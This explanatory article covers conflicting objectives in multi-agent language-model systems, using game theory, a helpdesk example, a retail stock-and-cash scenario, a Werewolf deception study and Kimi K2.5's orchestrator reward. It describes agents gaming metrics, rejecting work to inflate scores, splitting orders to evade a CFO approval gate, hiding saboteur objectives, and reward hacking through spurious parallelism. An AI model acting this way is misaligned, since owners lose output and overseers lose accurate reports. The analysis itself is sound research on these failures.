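# Separate objectives for each agent in multi-agent systems built on language models, and what happens when they conflict

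## What it means to give each agent its own objective

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a role, tools (such as search, a code editor or database access) and its own context, and by letting it act over several steps. The context is the running text the agent works from. In a multi-agent system, several such agents work on one job.

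Many of these systems are hierarchies. An orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines the results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) makes the same distinction between global planning agents, which handle task decomposition, resources and strategy, and local execution agents, which do the subtasks and report back. Agents on the same level are peers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes nested systems, in which an agent with a hard assignment breaks it up and brings in further agents, making it both a sub-agent and an orchestrator.

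In one step of the two-level hierarchy in *Multi²* (2026), the upper agent reads a description of the task and an observation of the environment, then issues a subgoal. The lower agent reads the subgoal and the same observation, but not the task description, and takes an action. Anything the owner wanted that is missing from the subgoal therefore has no influence on the action, unless a developer supplies it another way, such as in the lower agent's standing instructions. Han and colleagues want objectives to stay consistent from the overall goal down to each agent's smallest subtask, but they regard fitting all that context into the decomposed tasks as an unsolved problem.

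### Local utility, system objective and equilibrium

The system objective is what the owner wants from the whole system. An agent's local utility is the measure of success that developers prompt, train or select that agent to increase. Both depend on what all the agents do. If $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists the choices of $n$ agents, the system objective is $W(a)$ and agent $i$'s local utility is $u_i(a)$.

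A system objective usually has several terms. The one in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) adds up, over all tasks,

$$\alpha_Q Q + \alpha_M M - \alpha_T T - \alpha_C C - \alpha_R R,$$

which is solution quality and relevance to the mission, minus execution time, cost in tokens and risk, each with its own weight. A local utility may be just one such term. Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders*, describe a short-video platform whose main agent maximizes watch time while auxiliary agents each maximize one other signal, such as likes, follows or comments. They list among the risks of this design that the auxiliary agents may work at cross-purposes and harm the main objective. (That system came out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, and its agents are not language models. The division of objectives is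 the same.)

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, say that misalignment arises when maximizing an agent's own reward does not necessarily improve $W$. They build $W$ out of the agents' rewards, which seems too generous for many real systems: an owner can care about something that no agent's score records. Their measure of temptation is useful either way. The deviation gain of agent $i$ is the most it could add to its own score by changing its own choice while everyone else stays put:

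$$\Delta_i(a) = \max_{a_i'} u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the choices of all the other agents. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices at which this gain is zero for every agent. $W$ appears nowhere in that definition, so an equilibrium can be excellent for the owner or terrible.

Agents' objectives can be separate to different degrees. Hao and colleagues write a mixed-motive utility as $u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, v^{\text{col}}$, where $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agent's private payoff and the rest goes to a shared team payoff. At $\alpha_i = 0$ the agent works only for the team payoff, and at $\alpha_i = 1$ only for its own.

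### The helpdesk example

In an invented example, a helpdesk receives 100 tickets, and its owner wants as many solved as possible. An orchestrator passes each ticket to a triage agent and then to a solver.

The owner scores the triage agent on response time. The agent can forward a ticket in 2 minutes, or spend 6 minutes gathering details from the customer. If it forwards every ticket immediately, 40 of the 100 tickets reach the solver too vague to work on properly. The owner scores the solver on its completion rate, the share of accepted tickets that it solves. The solver solves 90% of clear tickets and 40% of vague ones, and it is allowed to reject the vague ones.

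| Triage agent | Solver | Tickets solved | Response time | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers details | Accepts all | 90 | 6 minutes | 90% |
| Forwards at once | Accepts all | 70 | 2 minutes | 70% |
| Forwards at once | Rejects vague tickets | 54 | 2 minutes | 90% |

With careful triage, all 100 tickets are clear and the solver solves 90. With fast triage, 60 tickets are clear and 40 are vague. If the solver rejects none, it solves 54 of the clear tickets and 16 of the vague ones, for a total of 70. If it rejects the vague ones, it solves only the 54 clear tickets.

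The triage agent scores better by forwarding tickets at once, whatever the solver does, because its time is 2 minutes instead of 6. When triage is fast, the solver's completion rate is 90% if it rejects the vague tickets and 70% if it accepts them, so it rejects them. Accepting even a few would lower its 90% average, because each has a 40% chance of success. Fast triage with rejection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination in which neither agent can improve its score by changing its own choice alone. It is also the worst outcome in the table, although both agents' scores look excellent, at 2 minutes and 90%.

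Careful triage takes 400 more minutes over the 100 tickets and leads to 20 more solved tickets than fast triage with every ticket accepted. An owner who values 20 minutes of triage time more than one solved ticket should therefore prefer fast triage. But saving triage time can't justify the rejections, because they save none and reduce the number of solved tickets by 16.

There are three different conflicts here. The triage agent and the solver are peers, and they conflict over whose performance suffers when a ticket is unclear. The triage agent saves four minutes, while the completion rate of a solver that accepts every ticket drops by 20 points.

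The rejections create a conflict between levels of the hierarchy. They raise the solver's rate from 70% to 90% without hurting the triage agent, so no peer has a reason to object. The owner is worse off, and so is the orchestrator if the owner judges it by tickets solved.

Each metric also conflicts with what it stands for, and would even if a single agent ran the whole helpdesk. The owner presumably chose response time because customers like quick help, but a ticket that goes through in 2 minutes and then comes back rejected counts as a quick response without helping the customer. Raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

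Fixing one of these conflicts doesn't necessarily fix the others. Suppose the owner scores the solver on the number of tickets it solves instead of the rate. Vague tickets now add 16 to its score, so it accepts them, and the total solved rises from 54 to 70. The triage agent still forwards tickets immediately, so recovering the last 20 requires changing the triage agent's score too. An owner who looks only at the completion rate can't tell that anything is wrong, because the rate is 90% in both the best case and the worst. This is an information asymmetry, since the solver has the rejected tickets in its context and the owner does not.

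Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that nearly the same pair of metrics, response efficiency and task completion rate, can miss cases where individually optimal responses add up to a poor collective outcome. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not measure how often this happens. They also say that the field has no unified framework for combining agent-level metrics into a judgement of the system.

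Economists worked out a closely related problem for human employees long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a principal, the party that delegates work, who can measure only part of a job. The worker divides effort between an unmeasured activity $t_1$ and a measured one $t_2$, and finds effort on either equally burdensome. Pay is $\alpha x + \beta$, where $x$ is a noisy measure of $t_2$. If $\alpha$ is above zero, only effort on $t_2$ earns money, so the worker moves all effort there. If the job is also worthless without some $t_1$, the best linear contract sets $\alpha = 0$ and pays a fixed wage, even when the worker does not mind risk. Their running example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who then neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests do not cover them. In the helpdesk, the clarity of a ticket is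 the unmeasured part of triage. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and will divide it as instructed. That is arguably more plausible for a language model than for a building contractor, though the model's "effort" has to mean something like steps, tokens or minutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also remark that piece rates "may be especially dysfunctional in large hierarchies", where people can shift attention from team work, in which individual contributions are hard to assess, to their own well-measured projects.

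### Three ways of giving an agent a utility

The simplest way to give an agent its own objective is to state it in the prompt, for example "your performance is your average response time". This takes almost no effort, doesn't change the model itself, and lets the developer change the objective between calls. But the model's behaviour may not follow the stated objective closely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They gave language models medical cases and asked them to decide between ill, not ill, and defer. Separately, they asked how probable the illness was. From the decisions and probabilities together, they estimated the penalties the model was in effect assigning to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Then they wrote a set of penalties into the prompt and repeated the estimate.

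If a model is told that a missed illness costs four times as much as a false alarm, and it cannot defer the decision, it should diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. When Yamin and colleagues included costs in the prompt, the models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but some shifted too little, some shifted too much, and a minority of cases went the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues also estimated the costs implied by each model's decisions under these prompts, and even those estimated costs matched only 74% to 77% of the decisions, depending on the model.

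An agent's objective can depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. In a lottery task in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents with a neutral prompt switched to the risky option when its reward reached around 125 tokens, while agents prompted to be risk-taking switched at 20. Slight changes in wording produced large shifts that were hard to predict. A developer who writes "respond quickly" into a triage prompt does not really know how much clarity the agent will give up for speed.

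The second way is to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer then doesn't need to state the objective in the prompt, and it persists from task to task. When several agents produce a joint result, the developer must also work out how much each one contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem.

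Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a variant without a reward signal. They defined two utility functions, computed the best choices under each in simple economic games, and trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each set of choices. One utility was purely self-interested, and the other balanced self-interest against a Kantian test, roughly what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They then had the agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, under prompts that either nudged them towards collusion or stressed competition. The untrained GPT-4o changed its prices most between the two prompts, the self-interested copy less, and the moral copy least. This is some evidence that such training makes an agent's behavior less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, though it comes from one base model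 in one market.

The third way is selection. The developer runs several candidates with different prompts, models or settings and keeps only the one that scores best. No individual agent changes, and none needs any information about the metric. For example, a helpdesk owner might try twenty triage prompts, none of which mentions speed, and keep the one with the lowest response time. The chosen agent would probably forward tickets immediately, though nothing in its prompt would explain why. There is less direct evidence on this kind of selection than on prompting or training. The closest arrangement that Ranganathan and colleagues describe is a coordinating agent that uses user signals to choose among competing agents' recommendations. It selects outputs for each request but does not remove agents from service.

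### Whether a prompted model has a utility function at all

The equilibrium calculation assumes that agents act to raise their scores. This is a reasonable approximation for an agent trained on its score, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for a model that has only been given a sentence about its score.

The case in favour is that models' choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and tested the consistency of their choices. Larger models were less often indifferent and less often had circular preferences (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x), and a single utility function described their choices more accurately. The paper concludes that models have value systems that guide their actions.

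Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work when it would bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models and predicted about 94% of held-out choices correctly, so the resulting rankings did describe what the models chose. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that, if the piece won, a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the pairs blind. The preferred outcome did not reliably produce better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, and pieces written for it won 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. By contrast, urging the model to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations.

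This is strong evidence against interpreting elicited preferences as motives, at least for this kind of work, but much weaker evidence against local utilities in the sense used here. That is because the incentive was an event in the world, such as lives saved in a particular country, whereas a triage agent's response time is much more like the direct instruction, which worked.

Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, take the sceptical position further. They argue that in reinforcement learning every update encodes the goal mathematically, whereas a prompt expresses an intention and gives the agent nothing formal to optimize. Citing earlier work, they expect two agents with opposed prompts to drift into agreement that satisfies neither stated objective, where game theory would predict competition.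 Their own experiment, about 60,000 simulated visits to a financial website, bears on this only indirectly. An added control layer raised the rate at which simulated visitors genuinely agreed to contact an adviser to 78.1%, from 46.1% for a chatbot with only a system prompt. This shows that outside steering helps in simulation, but it would also help if the prompted agents had goals and pursued them badly.

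The medical study supports something in between. Without any stated costs, the utilities that Yamin and colleagues estimated from behaviour accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The models' own descriptions of their priorities accounted for 24% to 60%. So the models' behaviour roughly fits a utility, but their descriptions are a poor guide to it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in games. Preferences fitted to models' stated choices were most consistently wrong about the player's own monetary payoff, even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. This is a problem because a player's own payoff is the closest thing in those games to a local utility.

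An agent that pursues its score imperfectly can help the owner. In economic games run by Lu and colleagues, untrained GPT-4o cooperated more than self-interest would justify and responded little to changes in payoffs. A triage agent like that might gather the details anyway, so the helpdesk would still solve 90 tickets, but the owner would find its response time disappointing. If the owner then retrained the agent on response time, or replaced it with a faster one, the total would fall towards 54. An equilibrium is therefore a fair forecast of where a system of trained and selected agents will end up. For agents that have only a prompt, it is closer to a hypothesis that has to be tested in experiments with the particular models and prompts.

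## Two agents with opposed targets: keeping stock and saving cash

The two helpdesk agents never interfered with each other. Each settled on the behaviour that raised its own score, and the owner lost tickets as a side effect. Agents that share a job for months can also react to each other's moves. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen in a retail company. They constructed the scenario and neither observed nor simulated it, and they say they had not yet seen a multi-agent system fail spectacularly and publicly in deployment.

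The company owns both agents and controls how both are set up. The stock agent's local utility is the fill rate, roughly how often a product is available when a customer orders it. The cash agent's local utility is to keep as little money as possible tied up in unsold goods. The scenario has five moves:

1. Product X occasionally sells out, so the stock agent raises its reorder quantities to hold three months of buffer stock.
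2. The cash agent registers the money sitting in slow-moving goods and starts delaying purchase orders.
3. The stock agent detects the delays and marks every order "critical" to force immediate processing.
4. The cash agent requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000.
5. The stock agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 each.

The company loses its bulk discounts. It runs out of goods when the delays succeed and overstocks when the priority orders get through.

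The first two moves are still about the business. A larger reorder changes how much the company holds, and a delay changes when it pays. The stock agent departs from this at move 3, because marking an order critical puts nothing on a shelf and only changes how the cash agent handles the order. The cash agent does so at move 4, when it restricts what the stock agent may order instead of judging whether an order is worth the money. (You could date this to move 2, since the delayed orders belong to the stock agent, but holding back payment is an ordinary way to manage cash.)

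From move 3 on, the company also loses information. If the stock agent labelled only a few orders "critical", the cash agent could see which ones could not wait, but the stock agent now labels every order that way. After move 5, the chief financial officer no longer sees large orders at all. These moves are possible only because someone allowed the stock agent to set its own priority labels and order sizes, and the cash agent to write approval rules.

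Reid and colleagues say that both agents technically achieve their metrics while profitability collapses. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the scenario, since stockouts lower the fill rate and overstock ties up cash. It could be true if the owner set targets loose enough for the agents to meet despite some bad weeks. Otherwise both scores would fall, and the owner would notice this conflict sooner than the one in the helpdesk.

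### A model of two agents revising one answer

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, worked out what happens in a much simpler setting. Two agents, W and U, take turns revising one shared answer, which is a list of numbers. Each has a fixed target, $w^*$ or $u^*$. On its turn, an agent starts from wherever the other left the answer and moves it part of the way towards its own target:

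$$\text{W's turn: } x \to x + \eta S_W (w^* - x), \qquad \text{U's turn: } x \to x + \eta S_U (u^* - x).$$

Here $x$ is the current answer and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$ come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly each agent pulls the answer in each direction. The agents are small one-layer networks trained to take this kind of step on linear regression problems (fitting a straight-line relationship to data), and they can't do anything except move the answer.

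An agent's pull grows with the distance from its target. As the answer approaches $w^*$, W's steps shrink and U's grow, until the two cancel. If the answer is a single number and the steps are small, it settles at

$$x = \frac{s_W w^* + s_U u^*}{s_W + s_U},$$

where $s_W$ and $s_U$ are the strengths of the two pulls. W misses its target by the distance between the targets multiplied by $s_U/(s_W+s_U)$, so its error depends on how far apart the objectives are and on the other agent's share of the total pull. Neither error is zero unless the targets coincide.

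As an invented example for the retail case, suppose the stock agent's target is 12 weeks of stock, the cash agent's is 2 weeks, and the most profitable level is 5. With equal pulls, the stock settles at 7 weeks and each agent misses its target by 5. If the stock agent pulls three times as hard, the stock settles at 9.5 weeks, and the misses are 2.5 weeks for the stock agent and 7.5 for the cash agent. In effect, the two agents minimize a weighted sum of their errors, with weights that nobody chose. The formula doesn't include the most profitable level, so the stock would settle there only if the stock agent's pull and the cash agent's happened to be in a ratio of 3 to 7, and nothing in the process pushes them toward that ratio.

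When the answer has many components, the same logic applies to each direction separately. In the simplest case, where the two matrices share the same principal directions, W's squared error is approximately

$$\sum_i (q_i d_i)^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between the targets along direction $i$ and $q_i$ is U's share of the total pull along it. An agent therefore does worst where the other's prompt gives the strongest pull. A cash agent whose prompt is full of examples about furniture would cost the stock agent most on furniture.

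The agents keep acting after the stock level settles. With equal pulls of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the stock agent raises the level to about 7.3 weeks on every turn and the cash agent lowers it to about 6.7, indefinitely. The model doesn't include false labels or approval rules, so it covers only the first two moves of the scenario, but it suggests why the later ones are tempting. An agent's error falls when its own pull rises, so each gains by pulling harder. If both double their pull, the average stays at 7 weeks and the swing roughly doubles, to between 6.4 and 7.6, so neither agent gains on average and the company's stock level becomes less stable. Cosentino and colleagues guarantee a single resting point only while step size times pull stays below 2 for each agent.

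In Cosentino and colleagues' experiments, the trained networks levelled off at the predicted errors. Even with targets about 6 degrees apart, neither agent reached zero error, and the errors grew as the angle between the targets widened. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but its prompt contained the formula for the step, so those runs mostly test whether the model can do the calculation. We don't yet know whether two language models with opposed instructions behave like this over a purchasing plan, and the researchers say their results don't directly explain collaboration on open-ended tasks.

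### Drift into agreement

Both the scenario and the model assume that agents hold on to their targets. Liss and colleagues instead expect prompted agents to drift into agreement. In their simulated financial website, a site agent tries to get a visitor to contact an adviser, while a visitor agent keeps up the resistance that fits its assigned persona. Neither has information about the other's objective. A governing layer chooses among four persuasion strategies, estimates the visitor's intent and limits how far the visitor's resistance score can move on each turn. Liss and colleagues used six personas and counted a success only if the visitor chose to contact an adviser and finished with resistance below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

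That rate rose from 46.1% to 78.1% overall, but the change varied widely by persona. Without the governing layer, the impatient young visitors agreed only 0.6% of the time and the fee-conscious sceptics 1.0%. The layer raised these rates by 68.7 and 62.8 percentage points. The other four personas agreed at least 90% of the time without it. The layer made little difference for three of them, but it lowered the rate for bereaved visitors from 90.1% to 65.6%, apparently by imposing a sales strategy where sympathy had been enough.

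This is weak evidence for drift. Liss and colleagues mention that during development they saw visitors agree without real engagement, but they did not measure how often. The example conversations they print from the ungoverned system show the opposite. In one, a sceptic's resistance climbs from 0.18 to 0.62 over four turns, and the session ends in deadlock. Where visitors did give in, the site agent got what its prompt asked for, so the outcome satisfied at least one side.

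*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It measured how often agents echo, meaning that they abandon their assigned role and start to mirror the other party, in more than 2,500 conversations across 66 configurations, mostly in transactional settings. Echoing occurred in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Reasoning models still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort did not lower the rate. Echoing tended to appear after about seven agent turns. Requiring structured responses at selected points cut the rate to 9%.

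So if a stock agent and a cash agent negotiate at length in free text, the cash agent may well end up arguing for more buffer stock. The company would then overbuy without any visible conflict between the agents. The five-move escalation seems more likely when each agent checks its own metric at the start of every purchasing cycle and communicates mainly through orders and approvals. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody appears to have tested it.

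### Changing one objective and leaving the role alone

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, tested more cleanly how one divergent objective affects a group. They used Werewolf, a game in which six players on the village side try to identify two hidden werewolves. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, the Seer learns one player's role and the Doctor protects one player. Each day everyone talks and then votes in secret on whom to exile. Fauchard and colleagues prompted one player to work for its own team as usual, only for its own survival, or for the other team's victory, without changing its role or abilities. They tested four language models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

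When everyone played for their own team, the village won 70.75% of games. One selfish player on the village side lowered that by 13.75 points on average. The drop was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in only one of the twelve combinations of model and village role, and with 30 games per combination, the evidence for any particular case is weak. One saboteur on the village side lowered the win rate significantly in all twelve. A Seer working for the werewolves did the most damage, lowering the village's win rate by up to 57 points.

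For the retail example, the selfish Doctor is the closest parallel, because it had a resource to allocate and a private reason to misallocate it. Doctors playing for the village protected themselves between 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model. Selfish ones did so between 24% and 70% of the time. Yet selfish players did not survive significantly more often, so the village paid for a benefit that nobody clearly received. (An abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the project, *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, says that misaligned agents often did achieve their own objectives.)

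Little of this showed in what the players said. Fauchard and colleagues converted the agents' private reasoning and public messages into numerical vectors, so that similar texts lie close together. The reasoning fell into separate groups by objective, while the messages overlapped heavily. The saboteurs' secret votes shifted markedly, but the votes that other players cast against them hardly changed. Twice a day, the experimenters asked each player whether anyone was pursuing an objective at odds with their role. In every setting, more than 90% of the unaltered players' answers were no.

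The messages still gave some evidence of a player's objective. Seers revealed their role in 36% of their messages when they played for the village, 20% when selfish and 22% when sabotaging. Someone comparing hundreds of games could notice this, but a player in a single game has nothing to compare against. Werewolf also rewards concealment, so it probably overstates how well a purchasing agent would hide a divergent objective. Even so, the retailer can probably learn more from the purchase log, where a run of $9,999 orders is visible, than from messages claiming urgent demand, which read the same whether or not the demand is real.

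### Who settles the trade-off

Reid and colleagues advise companies to control what agents can do, for instance with approval gates, instead of trying to perfect their reasoning. But in their scenario the stock agent gets around an approval gate. A weekly spending limit per supplier would be harder to evade than a limit per order, and the owner could also stop each agent from writing labels or rules that bind the other. That would block moves 3 to 5, but the two agents would still push the order quantity in opposite directions.

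The most direct remedy is to give the disputed decision to one agent and include both the cost of a lost sale and the cost of tied-up cash in its objective. There's little to gain from having two agents decide a single quantity. The second agent can still forecast cash and report the forecast. However, the owner must now say how much a stockout matters compared with cash, which nobody had to do when the targets were separate. None of these studies tests this arrangement on a stock-and-cash pair, but every move after the first was a response to the opposing agent, and this arrangement removes that opponent.

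A joint metric makes more sense when the agents make different decisions, such as when one orders goods and the other negotiates payment terms. Cosentino and colleagues recommend writing a common global objective into every agent's prompt. In the example with equal pulls, moving both targets halfway towards the profitable level of 5 weeks puts them at 8.5 and 3.5. The stock then settles at 6 weeks instead of 7, and each agent misses its target by half as much. Giving each agent some weight on the other's result works similarly, and a vote or a bargaining procedure is an alternative if the two departments legitimately want different things. But the choice of metric matters. *Factory-simulator* (2026), which describes a test environment for manufacturing decisions, cites earlier experiments by Jannelli and colleagues in which the arrangement with the smallest bullwhip effect, meaning the least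 amplification of order swings along a supply chain, was not the cheapest. An owner who responded to the retail chaos by scoring both agents on smooth ordering could therefore end up with higher costs.

The third option is another agent or control layer that governs the exchange. The website study is the largest test of this, but its governing layer worked towards the site's goal and limited the resistance score that helped define success. When resistance was falling, for instance, the visitor could not report a higher score. The 32-point gain is therefore partly a result of how the study measured success.

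Anthropic tried something similar in a real shop run by an agent based on its model Claude. It added a "CEO" agent to set targets and put more pressure on the shopkeeper agent to perform. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the overall results were mixed. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper new tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the CEO.

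Cosentino and colleagues have a more elegant version, in which a helper agent resets its own target every turn. The helper infers where the main agent is heading from its last step and moves the answer straight there. In the retail example, a cash agent that did this would take the stock to 12 weeks at once, which is faster but no more profitable. Such a helper is useful only if the main agent already has the right objective. The same goes for a governor. If its target is profit and it has the final say on quantities, it is the single decision-maker described in the first remedy, plus the expense of running two extra agents.

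A simulation could compare these options fairly easily. In *Factory-simulator*, buying ahead may protect deliveries but ties up cash, and researchers can vary how they organize the agents and what information each receives. Reid and colleagues suggest running several months of purchases, logging both agents' metrics alongside profit, and having a language model classify changes to orders as collaborative, adversarial or policy-gaming. The warning sign would be a rise in split orders and "critical" flags while both metrics hold steady. They also suggest plotting each week's fill rate and working capital against the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither measure can improve without worsening the other. The plot would reveal waste such as lost bulk discounts, but the owner would still need to compare profits to choose between the remedies, because the plot doesn't show which point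 on the frontier is best.

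## An orchestrator rewarded for finished subtasks and saved time: Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report, describes a system built by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. An orchestrator decides how many sub-agents to create, up to 100, and what each one does. Only the orchestrator learns from a score, whereas in the retail scenario two agents each worked to protect their own. Moonshot calls the system Agent Swarm and the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL).

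The sub-agents run on saved intermediate versions of the model. Training updates only the orchestrator's weights, so the orchestrator learns to use sub-agents much as it might learn to use a search engine.

Moonshot gives two reasons for not training both levels at once. One is credit assignment. A correct final answer can come out of a run in which several sub-agents did poor work, and a wrong one out of a run in which nearly all of them did well. If every sub-agent learned from the final result, training would reinforce a lot of bad work and discourage a lot of good work. The other reason is instability, which Moonshot doesn't explain in detail. A likely mechanism is that an orchestrator has to keep relearning what it can safely delegate if its sub-agents keep changing. (Moonshot does change them once itself: to save compute, it starts with small sub-agents and later moves to larger ones.)

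Frozen sub-agents never get better at their subtasks, so the orchestrator can only learn to work around their weaknesses. But freezing prevents any sub-agent from learning to raise its own score at the expense of the others. A score can still conflict with what it is meant to measure, and Moonshot had to deal with that in the orchestrator's reward.

### Two temporary bonuses

For a task $x$ and a solution $y$, the orchestrator's reward is

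$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the success and quality of the final result, which is what the owner wants. The orchestrator earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for creating sub-agents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the share of their assigned subtasks that they finish. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much these two bonuses count.

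Moonshot added the creation bonus to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. This could happen because an orchestrator that has barely learned to delegate will often do worse by delegating than by working alone. Training on results then reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator stops practising delegation before it gets good at it. The bonus keeps it practising by rewarding it for creating sub-agents.

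But the orchestrator can collect that bonus by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking. The second bonus is meant to counter this, since sub-agents with meaningless assignments should finish few of them.

An invented example shows how the terms interact and that the second bonus has its own weakness. Suppose both weights are 0.3 and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is 0.1 per sub-agent, capped at 1.

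| What the orchestrator does | Sub-agents | Share finished | Result alone | Result plus creation bonus | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | none assigned | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task well | 4 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Assigns vague subtasks | 10 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Assigns trivial subtasks | 10 | 100% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

With the creation bonus alone, ten pointless sub-agents score 0.85, while a good division of the task scores 0.82. Adding the finishing bonus raises the good division to 1.12, above the 0.91 for sub-agents given vague subtasks. But sub-agents given trivial subtasks finish them easily and bring the total to 1.15. Moonshot doesn't report that its orchestrator did this, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

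Reducing the weights does rule it out. In the example, a good division scores highest once both weights are below 0.25. Moonshot reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so the orchestrator ends up optimizing only the final result.

The published description gives no formula for either bonus, no starting weights and no test for when a subtask counts as finished. According to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot has also not disclosed the schedule for reducing the weights, or enough about the optimizer, the data and the effect of removing individual components for anyone else to reproduce PARL. Zhang describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for actual speedup over working serially, whereas Moonshot describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents. The difference matters because useless sub-agents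 would earn nothing from a speedup bonus.

### Critical steps

The saved time enters through a limit on how long a run may take. Moonshot divides a run into stages. In each stage $t$, the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of sub-agents that work in parallel. The length of the run in critical steps, $L$, is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\bigr),$$

where $T$ is the number of stages, $m_t$ is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ (usually one) and $s_{i,t}$ is the number that sub-agent $i$ takes. Because of the maximum, only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts.

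Suppose one agent working alone needs 60 steps. The orchestrator could instead spend one step creating four sub-agents that each take 15 steps, then one more step combining their results. The run would then take 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 critical steps. With twelve sub-agents, the slowest of which needs 50 steps, the run would take 1 + 50 + 1 = 52 critical steps. That is about three times as long as the balanced split, even with eight more sub-agents, because one sub-agent still does most of the work.

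Moonshot limits runs by critical steps instead of total steps, in both training and evaluation. With a limit of 40, for example, only the balanced split would finish. The orchestrator therefore still has a reason to delegate after both bonuses are gone, because on a large task it will run out of steps and get a poor result unless it delegates well. Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would usually struggle to complete within the step limit, such as searches across many independent sources, searches with several lines of reasoning, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

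Critical steps don't measure the total amount of work, though. If the orchestrator created twelve sub-agents, with three doing the same work on each quarter of the job, the run would still take 17 critical steps, but the total would rise from 62 steps to 182. Moonshot is right that excessive subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but they don't add critical steps either unless they lengthen the slowest branch. The owner would pay for roughly three times as much computation, and the run would be no faster.

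Moonshot does control token use elsewhere in its training. Its Toggle method alternates between phases with and without a token budget, and enforces the budget only on problems that the model already solves often enough. On an earlier model, this cut output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. But the PARL formula has no term for token use, and Moonshot does not say whether any budget covers the tokens that sub-agents use.

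### Results with and without the swarm

*Kimi K2.5* reports results on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of difficult research questions that require web browsing. In WideSearch, the system must compile large tables of facts, and its score, item-F1, combines the share of requested entries it found with the share of its entries that were right. Moonshot's own Swarm Bench covers open-web search, batch downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts.

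| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent, history cleared when full | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (item-F1) | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm gains 17.8 points over a single agent with no context management, but only 3.5 points over the same agent with a crude fix that deletes its history whenever the context gets too long (74.9, in the middle column). Moonshot highlights the larger gain, but I'd put more weight on the smaller one. Without context management, a single agent that fills its context fails the question. Sub-agents avoid this by having their own contexts, so much of the 17.8 probably has nothing to do with good delegation. The same may apply to WideSearch, where the single agent also had no context management. Moonshot built Swarm Bench from tasks that suit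 parallel work, so the large gain there is unsurprising.

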